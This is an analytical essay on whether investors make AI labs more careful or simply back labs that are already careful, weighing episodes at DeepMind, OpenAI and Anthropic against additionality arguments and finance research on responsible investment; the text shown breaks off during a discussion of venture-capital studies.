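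Some evidence of investor influence is much stronger than the rest, and a lab doing what an investor asked is weak evidence if the lab was likely to do it anyway. In an example with invented numbers, an investor asks a lab for a delay, and a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the investor influences the lab. The lab would delay 90 percent of the time if the investor has influence and 60 percent of the time, for its own reasons, if he doesn't. Seeing a delay therefore raises the probability of influence only from 50 to 60 percent.

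Now suppose she looks for an email in which the founder admits that the lab would have released the model without the request. She might find one in 30 percent of cases with influence and 1 percent of cases without it. Finding one raises the probability of influence from 50 to about 97 percent. Not finding one lowers it only to about 41 percent, because most such emails stay private.

The evidence on AI labs is mostly weaker than such an email. It consists of press reports based on unnamed sources, participants' own accounts and, for OpenAI, sworn testimony. Witnesses can go to prison for lying, but they still have reputations and sometimes shares to protect.

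### DeepMind's sale to Google, 2014

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, The Information reported that DeepMind's founders had pushed for an ethics board to set rules for how Google could use their technology. Other press reports said the board was a condition of the sale. The founders had leverage because Google wanted the company and they could refuse to sell.

The reports credit DeepMind's founders with the idea, and there is no public evidence that Tallinn or any other investor proposed it. Tallinn may have supported it, since he was a director of the company. But Legg had been worrying about AI since before DeepMind existed, so the founders could have made the request without an investor prompting them.

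Years later, Google had still not said who sat on the ethics board, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever changed a decision. DeepMind's founders also kept asking for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without giving them the separate legal structure they wanted. The founders had the most leverage over Google just before the sale, and a board with no published members or powers gave them little to enforce afterwards.

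The episode slightly favours the view that investors choose labs that are already careful, because the founders seem to have wanted the safeguard regardless of who invested. Google, as the new owner, limited what the founders could get, but the episode doesn't show whether Google made DeepMind less careful.

### Two funders at OpenAI, 2017

Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about wanting influence. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), it wrote that it expected its $30 million grant to bring benefits mainly through a partnership with OpenAI, and only secondarily through the work the money would fund. OpenAI had asked the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation replied with a larger proposal, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

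Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He had a formal vote, regular access and $10 million a year to offer, which gave him more ways to influence the lab than most small investors have.

The grant page also contains good evidence of selection. The foundation described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. But before the grant, OpenAI published material closer to the foundation's view, and by March 2017 the foundation knew of no clear disagreement.

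The two organisations also had personal ties. Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised the foundation on technical matters. Both men were already at OpenAI and could argue for alignment research there, so any increase in that research afterwards may not have come from the foundation's influence.

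The foundation planned to ask each year whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". No public account describes a decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, he said that the board seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. The seat did not prevent OpenAI from creating its profit-making arm or taking Microsoft's first investment during the three years of the grant, though there is no evidence that Karnofsky wanted to prevent either.

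The grant may have had its largest effect through a later director, Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. She joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Toner later voted to dismiss Altman. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but without evidence that he played a part in her appointment, the grant's influence through her is only a possibility.

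Musk was the other funder who pressed OpenAI in 2017. Sutskever described the dispute under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). After an OpenAI system beat an elite player at a video game in August 2017, the founders concluded that further progress would take a far bigger computer and began discussing ways to pay for it, including a profit-making structure. Musk did not object to the structure, but he insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. The founders could not agree, and he left the board in early 2018.

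Musk was OpenAI's best-known donor and had said for years that he worried about AI, yet he could not get the control he asked for. That is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have responded to a different request, such as one for more testing. The timing is more informative, because the founders already needed computing power and were considering a profit-making structure two years before Microsoft invested.

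### Tallinn at Anthropic, 2021 to 2023

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round but turned down a board seat. He told Hsu in 2026 that he saw a seat as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. He gave up formal influence over the company to stay free to campaign, and argued for giving a seat to Muehlhauser.

Muehlhauser did join the board and left in 2024. This is the closest thing to a successful request in Tallinn's public record at Anthropic, but the founders could easily have chosen Muehlhauser without Tallinn's support, because he worked at Open Philanthropy, which already had close ties to them. No public record shows what Muehlhauser argued for on the board or whether he changed a vote.

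A clearer test came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause their most advanced experiments for six months. Tallinn helped initiate the letter, but Anthropic didn't sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn said he was disappointed with Anthropic and the other labs he had funded.

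Google had recently invested $300 million in Anthropic, so a growth-focused investor is one possible reason for the refusal. But the founders had started the company to build frontier models, and a pause would have interrupted that plan regardless of who invested. Clark's explanation also fits any company with such a policy. Leading the first round did not give Tallinn enough influence to get the company to sign.

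He doesn't seem to have expected more. He had already told Hsu that ordering Amodei to stop "wouldn't work", and in 2026 he said he didn't think he could make any of the companies do something it didn't want to do. He saw himself as someone who helps good things happen and denied coordinating anything behind the scenes.

Tallinn also said in 2023 that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. He did not claim to have asked for the delay. If his account is right, Anthropic delayed a product for its own reasons but would not endorse a pause that its first lead investor wanted. This suggests that investors choose cautious labs more than they make labs cautious, although most of the evidence comes from one investor, who may underestimate his effect.

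### The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman by four votes to none. Sutskever, one of the four, had prepared a report for the other directors in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was not conducive to developing safe AGI. Sutskever testified that he had gathered the evidence for about a year, according to RTÉ. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

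Investors did not cause the dismissal. Toner testified at the trial that the board acted without input from Microsoft, other investors or customers (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The directors also kept their plans from the people best able to resist them.

Three groups could then press the board to reverse its decision.

OpenAI's employees had the most direct leverage, because the company was worth little without them. Hundreds said they would leave. Some were probably loyal to Altman, and others doubted the board, which had explained very little. They also had money at stake, as the crisis reportedly threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Later testimony suggests that their reaction was not entirely spontaneous. McCauley testified that the board had received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff and calling the dismissal an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

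Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI over three deals but had no vote on the nonprofit's board, so it applied pressure by announcing jobs for everyone at OpenAI. It could do this because it was a huge employer that already ran OpenAI's computers, which an ordinary shareholder would not have been. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that people at first simply left and then talked about starting a new company, which worried him. He wanted to "hang onto the band" one way or another, meaning the people who had created the technology.

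OpenAI's other investors had the least leverage. The press reported at the time that some were considering legal action against the board. But they had invested in the for-profit arm, which gave them no power to replace the nonprofit's directors, and the nonprofit's duty was to its mission.

After five days the board reinstated Altman, and Sutskever voted with the others. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". The employees' threat to leave therefore seems to have been the immediate cause. Microsoft's offer made that threat more credible by giving them somewhere to go with plenty of computing power. Many might still have left without it, for the new company that Nadella feared, but the offer would have achieved nothing if the employees had been unwilling to leave.

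McCauley said that the board had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The pressure that defeated the board came from an investor offering jobs to the staff, which a nonprofit can't prevent even if it denies investors votes.

The effect on safety conduct is less clear. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. OpenAI disbanded her team in 2024. It also disbanded the Superalignment team, which studied how to control extremely powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left that May. Campbell said OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without this work.

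She had also seen the company focus more on products during her years there, so the change may have begun before the crisis. In their reported testimony, neither she nor Sutskever linked the closures to a request from Microsoft. The episode is good evidence that an investor helped decide who ran OpenAI, but only suggestive evidence that this made the lab less careful.

### Money for a new structure, 2024 and 2025

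OpenAI's next large funding rounds came with written conditions. According to press reports, investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This is staged financing with an explicit deadline, and it gave investors the clearest leverage in any of the eight episodes.

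OpenAI's leaders needed little persuading to restructure, because they had discussed profit-making structures since 2017 and thought they needed the capital. *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers used recorded testimony at the trial from McCauley and the former technology chief Mira Murati to show that leaders considered massive outside investment necessary. The conditions probably affected when OpenAI restructured and how much investors gained from it more than whether OpenAI wanted to restructure.

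Investors gained a great deal from the October 2025 restructuring. Piedmont Exedra reports that it removed the cap on Microsoft's return, and that Nadella acknowledged Microsoft now holds a larger stake in the business than the nonprofit does.

The restructuring gave Microsoft rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, a change that could matter directly for safety. Microsoft's early agreements gave it no such rights, so the nonprofit could have kept OpenAI's most powerful systems from its largest commercial partner. OpenAI can still decide not to release a dangerous system, but it gave up one legal ground for keeping such a system out of commercial use.

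Microsoft's earlier investments had bought other kinds of access. Nadella said getting the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Over the three deals, Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI, eventually rising to one for every ten OpenAI employees. It also gained the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. None of these rights lets Microsoft order a release, but they give it far more knowledge of the lab than Tallinn had of Anthropic.

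OpenAI's nonprofit kept control despite pressure from investors. OpenAI had planned to weaken that control, but after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Both attorneys general approved the final arrangement in October, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The foundation kept its powers over directors and releases. Regulators were a strong counterweight to investors in this case, and someone who looked only at the investors' conditions would have expected the nonprofit to lose more.

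David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly evaluating what it got in return. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford. They were arguing about money, and a nonprofit that made a bad deal could still supervise safety well.

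This episode is strong evidence that investors can change a lab's legal structure, at least when its leaders also want the change. It is much weaker evidence that investors affect how safely a lab behaves, because nothing in the public record links the new structure to a particular test, delay or release.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon, early 2026

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. The Pentagon later demanded that AI companies with defence contracts allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, Axios reported in mid-February 2026 (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). Later that month, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's final demand (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses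 to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026).

The investors' efforts became public only in early March. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), citing seven people familiar with the talks, reported that Amodei had spoken to Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives. Other investors were approaching people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors feared that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this would force military contractors to stop using its models in any part of their business, though Anthropic disputed that he had the power to require this.

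The contract brought in only about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but sales to businesses made up about 80 percent, so investors had good reason to press for a settlement. They reportedly repeated their support for the company and wanted it to find a solution that avoided the ban. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated, and one person called this "an ego and diplomacy problem". Reuters did not report that investors as a group had asked him to drop either limit.

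Individual investors disagreed about the limits themselves. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he did not agree with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help. The company had about 270 other investors, so the views of a few small ones can't have mattered much.

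Amazon's view mattered more. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people briefed on a meeting with Hegseth, who said Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up. Other large investors also said nothing in public. Their silence doesn't show disapproval, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did send a letter expressing concern about the Pentagon's treatment of a supplier, without naming Anthropic.

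Anthropic kept both limits and lost the contract. Amodei told investors that the company would keep working towards a solution, so the investors may have affected his tone or his willingness to keep talking. He could also have wanted to keep talking anyway. Axios still described the dispute as unresolved in June.

The founders' convictions are the simplest explanation for the refusal. One investor told Mathews about a dinner in 2023, when Anthropic was raising $750 million, where Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the dangers of AI. The investor was impressed, and believed that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Someone who invested after that dinner would have had little reason to be surprised by what happened in 2026, as we would expect if investors choose labs that already behave safely.

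But other pressures also favoured refusal. Some investors thought that Amodei would alienate employees and customers who admired his stand if he gave in. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic's projected annual revenue rose from $14 billion to about $19 billion within a few weeks. Even an investor who cared only about growth might have told him to hold firm. OpenAI also said that its own agreement with the Pentagon contained the same two limits. If the terms are equivalent, a lab could ask for them without having Anthropic's investors.

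### A call to slow down before a listing, September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing fits poorly with the idea that founders routinely adjust to what investors want before anyone asks. Anthropic reportedly hoped for a valuation of about $2 trillion, and the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that investors would demand a substantial discount if the safety warnings were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

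Brad Gerstner, the founder of Altimeter Capital, publicly backed Amodei. His firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round and had also invested in OpenAI. "Anthropic will IPO," he wrote. "The market knows how to price risk." He had an obvious interest in keeping buyers calm. There is no public evidence that an investor asked Amodei to withdraw his call or delay it until after the listing. If one did, the pressure would have come from the price buyers were willing to pay.

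Amodei's call is therefore some evidence against the strongest version of anticipatory adjustment. The evidence would be stronger if the proposals had been expensive for Anthropic. Hindustan Times argued that none of them would seriously hurt Anthropic's business, because its models were already intelligent enough for most of the companies paying for them. A pause might even help Anthropic if it also applied to the makers of cheaper open-source models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, likewise said that slower releases would not undermine OpenAI's revenue growth.

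Anthropic was also not entirely free to stay quiet about AI's risks. Its researchers had spent the previous week publicly warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Companies must disclose known risks before they list their shares, and the law professor John Coffee pointed out that doing so limits their liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens. Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years, so investors would have found sudden optimism strange.

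Altman said the same day that OpenAI would not list in 2026, because "everything happening with safety" made it an ill-advised moment. The decision may not have meant giving up money for safety, since OpenAI had earlier indicated that it was unlikely to be ready to list before 2027. Delaying a listing is also different from delaying a model. Outsiders can't tell whether safety, slow paperwork or fear of a poor price mattered most.

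### How far each episode favours each explanation

The ratings below combine the strength of the evidence with its relevance to safety conduct. An episode favours selection if the lab seems to have held its position before the pressure began, and influence if a funder's action seems to have changed the result. "Neither" means the episode fits both explanations about equally well, or something else explains it better.

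| Episode | What funders wanted | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale, 2014 | No known request from investors; the founders wanted an ethics board | Google agreed but disclosed little | Selection, weakly |
| Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | More attention to safety and governance | A board seat, but no known change to a decision | Selection, weakly |
| Musk at OpenAI, 2017 | Control and a majority stake | No agreement, and Musk left | Neither |
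| Tallinn at Anthropic, 2021–2023 | A trusted director and a six-month pause | The director joined; Anthropic did not sign the letter | Selection, moderately |
| Altman's removal and return, 2023 | Microsoft wanted to keep the staff together | Altman returned and two directors left | Influence, moderately on leadership and weakly on safety |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025 | A new structure, by a deadline | Investors gained rights; the nonprofit kept control | Influence, strongly on structure and weakly on safety |
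| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | A settlement and better diplomacy | Anthropic kept both limits | Selection, moderately |
| The call to slow down, 2026 | No known request | One large investor backed Amodei; OpenAI put off its own listing | Neither |

Funders got the most when they controlled something the lab needed immediately and asked for something its leaders could accept. Microsoft could employ the staff who were threatening to leave, and the investors of 2024 and 2025 could withhold billions from leaders who already wanted a new structure. Nobody in these episodes is known to have used that much leverage to demand a safety test or a delayed release, so the failures of safety-motivated funders don't show that a demand backed by such leverage would fail.

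The public record also leaves out most of the requests that labs quietly grant, because refusals are more likely to end in a public quarrel. Suppose a lab grants 12 of an investor's 20 private requests, but the press hears about only 1 of the successes and 4 of the refusals. To an outsider, the investor's success rate looks like 20 percent, when it is actually 60 percent. Growth-focused investors' successes may be even harder to see, because a lab that shortened its testing to please them would have good reason to hide it.

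The record also leaves out requests that investors never made. An investor who agrees with a founder has nothing to ask for, and one who expects a refusal may not bother to ask, as Tallinn didn't with Amodei. A founder may also change her plans before an investor has to speak. All three cases leave no request on record, so the lack of one doesn't show whether an investor chose a lab that already agreed, had too little power to change it, or influenced it without asking.

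## Whether the labs would have been funded anyway

An investor who selects a lab without changing any decision inside it can still influence safety across the AI industry, because her money may determine whether the lab exists, how fast it grows, or which other investors it depends on. Suppose an industry has two labs of equal size, one scoring 8 for safety conduct and the other 2 (invented figures), so the average is 5. If a safety-motivated investor's money lets the careful lab grow to twice the size of its rival, the average weighted by size rises to 6, though neither lab behaves any differently.

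An investment creates a lab or speeds up its growth only if nobody else would have supplied the money. Additionality is the extent to which an investment brings about something that other money would not have. If an investment has no additionality, any effect it has must come from who the investor is. Someone who thinks founders decide how a lab behaves can still think investors matter a great deal, because their money may decide which founders get to run a lab.

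### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn's plan to displace investors who don't care about safety assumed that the labs would find funding somewhere. If a lab sells a fixed number of shares, any he buys leave fewer for a growth fund. According to Semafor, he has invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups.

"Plan A failed," he said in 2023. He complained of a "dissonance between privately being concerned" and publicly avoiding any step that would address the problem. So he was disappointed in people who already cared, and keeping careless investors out could not fix that. He still thought Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such models. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power labs may use to train them.

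Scale was also a problem for the plan. Even a $100 million investment by Tallinn in Anthropic's May 2026 round would have displaced only 0.15 percent of the $65 billion raised.

A growth fund that fails to get into one lab can also put its money into a competitor. Venture firms traditionally avoided backing rivals, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Sequoia, which had already invested in OpenAI and xAI, was set to invest in Anthropic. A fund with stakes in several labs may respond to being shut out of one by buying more shares in another.

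### Could Anthropic have raised the money elsewhere?

Tallinn defended his investment on an internet forum, in reply to a critic whose essay argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI while claiming to make it safer. The critic thought Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz. He also thought the company had relied on a wider community of people worried about AI, whose leading figures gave it legitimacy and encouraged engineers to apply for jobs there.

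Tallinn stood by his claim that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere. He thought that pointing to investors who shared their aims had plausibly helped the founders recruit at first, but he wasn't sure. The critic then accepted that venture firms would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway. By the end they disagreed more about how much the investors' names had helped than about the money.

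Another early investor, Anj Midha, remembers things differently. According to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned Anthropic down in its early days. Like Tallinn, Midha has an interest in his version, since his decision to invest looks better if almost everyone else refused.

Their accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. A lab can raise enough money even if most investors decline. If Anthropic had asked 200 more investors and they had agreed at the same rate of 1 in 22, it would have gained about nine more backers. But finding them would have taken time, and if losing Tallinn and Moskovitz had delayed the start of a frontier lab by a year, that would have been a real effect.

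FTX's money was probably harder to replace. Its $500 million was about four times the whole of Anthropic's first round, bringing the total to $624 million, and it arrived before ChatGPT made investors eager to fund language models. FTX may have done more than any other early investor to speed up Anthropic's growth, but its shares carried no votes. Google invested within about a year, so FTX may only have made that growth happen sooner.

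Investors were competing to fund Anthropic by the time it was two years old. Clark reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment at that valuation, though the company had made very little revenue. In late April 2026, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to invest (Garfinkle, 2026). Some people were so eager to own shares that they wired hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking that the shares existed. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, was one of six co-leaders of a round that also included Blackstone, Fidelity and Jane Street. If any one of these investors had dropped out, the others would probably have replaced it within days.

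A funding round's valuation is poor evidence of whether other investors would have supplied the money. In January 2024 Semafor reported that Anthropic had wanted a lower valuation, while some people in Silicon Valley wondered whether it was having trouble raising funds. Outsiders would see the same low valuation in both cases. Founders may also accept a low valuation so that they can choose their investors, as Anthropic's founders may have done in 2021. If so, they at least believed that it mattered who invested.

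### What the replaced money changes

An investor usually adds some funding that a lab would not otherwise have raised, but less than the full amount she invests. In a hypothetical example, a lab raises $100 million, including $40 million from a safety-motivated investor. Without her, other investors would have replaced $30 million of her money, and the lab would have raised $90 million. Her investment therefore added $10 million, enough for two more months if the lab spends $5 million a month.

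The other $30 million buys 6 percent of the company no matter who invests it. The lab has the same number of computers and researchers either way, so this part of her investment can make a difference only through who owns the shares.

If she invests in place of a growth fund, that changes who holds the votes, if the shares have any. Six percent will rarely settle a vote, but it might help her get a board seat that the fund would otherwise have taken. Her investment also changes who has to agree if the lab runs short of cash and needs its existing investors again. If she takes no seat, makes no requests and invests no more than the fund would have, the lab probably behaves as it would have without her, unless the founders adjust to what they think she wants.

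Her reputation may matter more than her shares. An engineer who trusts her might join the lab because she backed it. That effect hardly depends on how much she invested, so $1 million might have been enough. Such hiring doesn't necessarily improve safety, since an engineer worried about AI risk may make a frontier lab more careful, more capable, or both.

The investors she displaced still have their $30 million. Suppose she would otherwise have kept her own money out of AI. If they spend theirs on property, AI labs gain only the extra $10 million in total. If they invest it in rival labs, the industry gains $40 million, of which $30 million goes to labs she didn't choose. An investor who displaces investors careless about safety at one lab can therefore speed up competition between labs.

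### When everyone's money is replaceable

Wei Dai's main reasons for refusing to invest did not depend on whether the company would have been funded without him. He has written that he did not want to signal approval, or to get personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. In February 2026 he estimated that the investment would have returned 350 times his money, and said he did not regret turning it down.

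These reasons hold even if his refusal made no difference to Anthropic's funding. Tallinn had also hesitated because investing would signal approval, and he discussed it with Yudkowsky around the time he invested. He has since tried to imagine a world in which he declined, and he doesn't think it would be obviously better.

But Tallinn conceded that his critics have a point if he thinks of investing as a policy that others like him also follow, instead of as a single act. He put this in terms of functional decision theory, which roughly tells a person to choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Wei Dai, who helped develop such ideas, doubts that human decisions are linked closely enough for the theory to apply.

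Suppose four safety-motivated investors each supply $25 million of a $100 million round, and growth funds would supply up to $40 million if there were room. If one of the four withdraws, the growth funds fill the gap and the round is still $100 million, so no single investor has additionality. If all four withdraw, the round shrinks to $40 million, so together they add $60 million.

The critic thought people worried about AI should have jointly refused to help another lab get started. He accepted that the community would then have alienated Anthropic's founders, lost its influence over them, and given up the profits. The refusal would have worked only if growth funds had been short of money or interest in 2021. Midha's account makes such a shortage more plausible than Tallinn's does, but by 2026 a joint refusal would have achieved very little.

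### When responsible money changes what a company does

In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) ask when a socially responsible investor can change a company's conduct even though other investors will fund almost anything profitable. In their model, an entrepreneur chooses between clean production and dirty production, which is more profitable but does more harm to other people. Profit-seeking investors have unlimited money and compete with each other, so they accept any terms that repay them on average. A socially responsible fund can also offer funding.

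A lab founder could face the same choice. In this invented example, she earns 10 if she hurries and causes 8 of harm to others, but if she is careful she earns 6 and causes none. Growth funds will finance either plan, so a founder who cares only about money hurries. To change her mind, the responsible fund has to make up the 4 she would lose.

How much the fund will pay depends on which harm it counts. Under what Oehmke and Opp call a narrow mandate, it counts only the harm done by companies it owns. If it doesn't invest in the hurried lab, it counts none of that lab's harm, so it never pays the 4. It buys shares in labs that are careful anyway, earns a normal return and doesn't change how any lab behaves.

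Under an impact mandate, the fund compares what happens if it invests with what would happen if it didn't. Staying out now counts as 8 of harm, because the lab will hurry with someone else's money. If the fund gives that harm a weight of γ, it pays when

γ × 8 ≥ 4,

that is, when it cares about harm to others at least half as much as it cares about its own money.

The founder's conscience enters the calculation in the same way. If she gives the harm a weight above one half, she will be careful anyway, and the fund can't change her choice. If she gives it a weight of one quarter, hurrying is worth 8 to her (10 minus a quarter of 8) and being careful is worth 6, so the fund needs to offer her only 2 to be careful. The fund therefore has to offer the least to a founder who is already close to being careful on her own.

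The fund can also pay by helping a careful company grow. Investors can't take all of a founder's revenue, because she would have no reason to work hard. Let A be the founder's own money, π the expected profit per unit of size, and ξ the expected revenue per unit that she has to keep to stay motivated. Profit-seeking investors will then fund her up to a size of

A / (ξ − π).

With A = 10 and ξ = 0.5, a hurried lab with π = 0.3 can reach a size of 50, but a careful one with π = 0.1 only 25. If the founder cares only about money, the fund's best offer is to let the careful lab grow to 50 as well, which costs the fund 10. Oehmke and Opp find that the two kinds of investor complement each other in this situation. Together they make the careful company larger than either kind would alone, partly because the threat of dirty production makes the fund willing to pay more.

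### Does the theory fit AI labs?

The assumption that profit-seeking money is abundant fits Anthropic very well in 2026. If Midha is right, it fits less well in 2021, and early safety-motivated investors had more effect on whether Anthropic existed, which is a separate question from whether they made it more careful.

The theory also says that a responsible investor must accept a lower return than she could get elsewhere. Tallinn's account suggests the reverse, because the founders turned down a better price, so nobody had to pay them to be careful. The model would predict this for founders who were going to be careful anyway, and whom a responsible fund therefore can't change. The 350-fold return doesn't settle the matter, since an investor in 2021 could have expected to lose everything. But no early backer is known to have paid extra in exchange for a promise about safety.

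Such a promise would be hard to write into a contract. The model assumes that investors can see which kind of production a company has chosen and can specify it in a contract. It is easy to tell whether a power company has closed its coal plant, but people disagree about how much testing makes an AI model safe to release. Oehmke and Opp suggest that, if a contract won't work, the responsible fund pay a premium for the voting shares while profit-seekers buy non-voting ones. Anthropic has sold non-voting shares, but investors cannot buy the decisive votes.

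A responsible fund also needs enough money to make a difference. In a 2019 draft, Oehmke and Opp listed three conditions for responsible and financial investors to complement each other: a sufficient supply of responsible capital, a broad concern for harm, and a shortage of finance for clean production. Anthropic may have met the condition of scarce finance in its first two years. In 2026, a fund would have had to add noticeably to a $65 billion round to make Anthropic larger than growth investors alone would have made it.

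Tallinn and his critic disagree most about whether a careful company does more good than harm. In most industries it seems safe to assume that it does, so helping it grow is an achievement. The critic thinks that even a careful frontier lab makes the world more dangerous by speeding up its rivals, and Tallinn himself called the founding of Anthropic "proliferation". If they are right about the danger, the money did more damage the less likely it was that others would have funded the lab anyway.

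Oehmke and Opp would rank investments by the harm each dollar avoids, so a heavily polluting company can be a better choice than a clean one. A safety-motivated investor following this rule would look for a careless lab whose founder was open to a deal. Anthropic would rank highly only if her money made a careful lab larger and that growth was beneficial.

### Giving away the proceeds

Tallinn now describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders can raise money without him, that he gives away more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

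This policy works best when the lab would have raised the same amount without the investment. The lab then makes the same decisions, but some of its profits pay for safety work instead of going to a growth fund's clients. In the earlier example, replacing the $30 million did not change the lab's size. At the 350-fold return that Wei Dai missed, that sum would have become $10.5 billion.

Tallinn's actual giving has been much smaller. Grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving doesn't appear in the fund's list. Much of his wealth was in shares of private companies, which are hard to sell. He admits the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because the money would come too late. Anthropic's listing should help once early holders can sell.

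An investor who follows this policy wants a high return, while one who wants to change a lab's conduct has to be willing to give up some return, so the same dollar can't serve both aims equally well. Tallinn's third argument also has a counterargument. If Anthropic does extremely well, donors who already own its shares will have plenty of money, so an extra dollar will be worth less to them. Safety work may need more money if AI advances quickly, but more money will also be available for it.

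Wei Dai isn't convinced that profits from a lab he considers dangerous would do clear enough good to justify investing in it. He finds it hard to identify people and projects that he is confident won't do more harm than good, and he often regretted his past attempts to support others. Tallinn agrees that nobody can be sure whether the safety work he funds makes up for any harm his investments do.

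Donors may also go easy on a company that makes them rich. The critic warned that investing can make it socially harder to speak out later. Tallinn backed the 2023 pause letter despite owning shares, but other donors may find it harder to speak out.

Grants could still affect how labs behave by paying for research that labs adopt or for campaigns that lead to new laws. Comparing labs by investor would mostly miss this effect. If a grant pays for a better safety test and every lab starts using it, all the labs behave more safely, but the gap between labs with safety-motivated investors and the rest may stay the same.

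## What studies of other companies found

Finance researchers also have to separate influence from selection, but they can use records of thousands of start-ups and listed companies. Most of their work measures commercial success, and only the research on responsible investment funds measures anything close to safety conduct.

### Experienced investors and stock market listings

Companies backed by experienced venture capitalists go public more often than those backed by novices. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) tried to measure how much of the difference comes from what the investors do and how much comes from selection, which he calls "sorting".

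Chicago Booth's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* describes an earlier version of the research, which used 1,666 investments that 75 venture capitalists made between 1982 and 1995. The study measured investors' experience by how many investments they had already made, and counted an investment as a success if the company eventually went public.

In simplified form, a company's prospects of going public depend on

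b × E + q,

where E is the investor's experience, b is the effect of that experience, and q is the quality of the company. Investors can see parts of q that a researcher can't, such as how impressive the founder is in person. If experienced investors pick companies with a higher q, a plain comparison of success rates makes b look too large.

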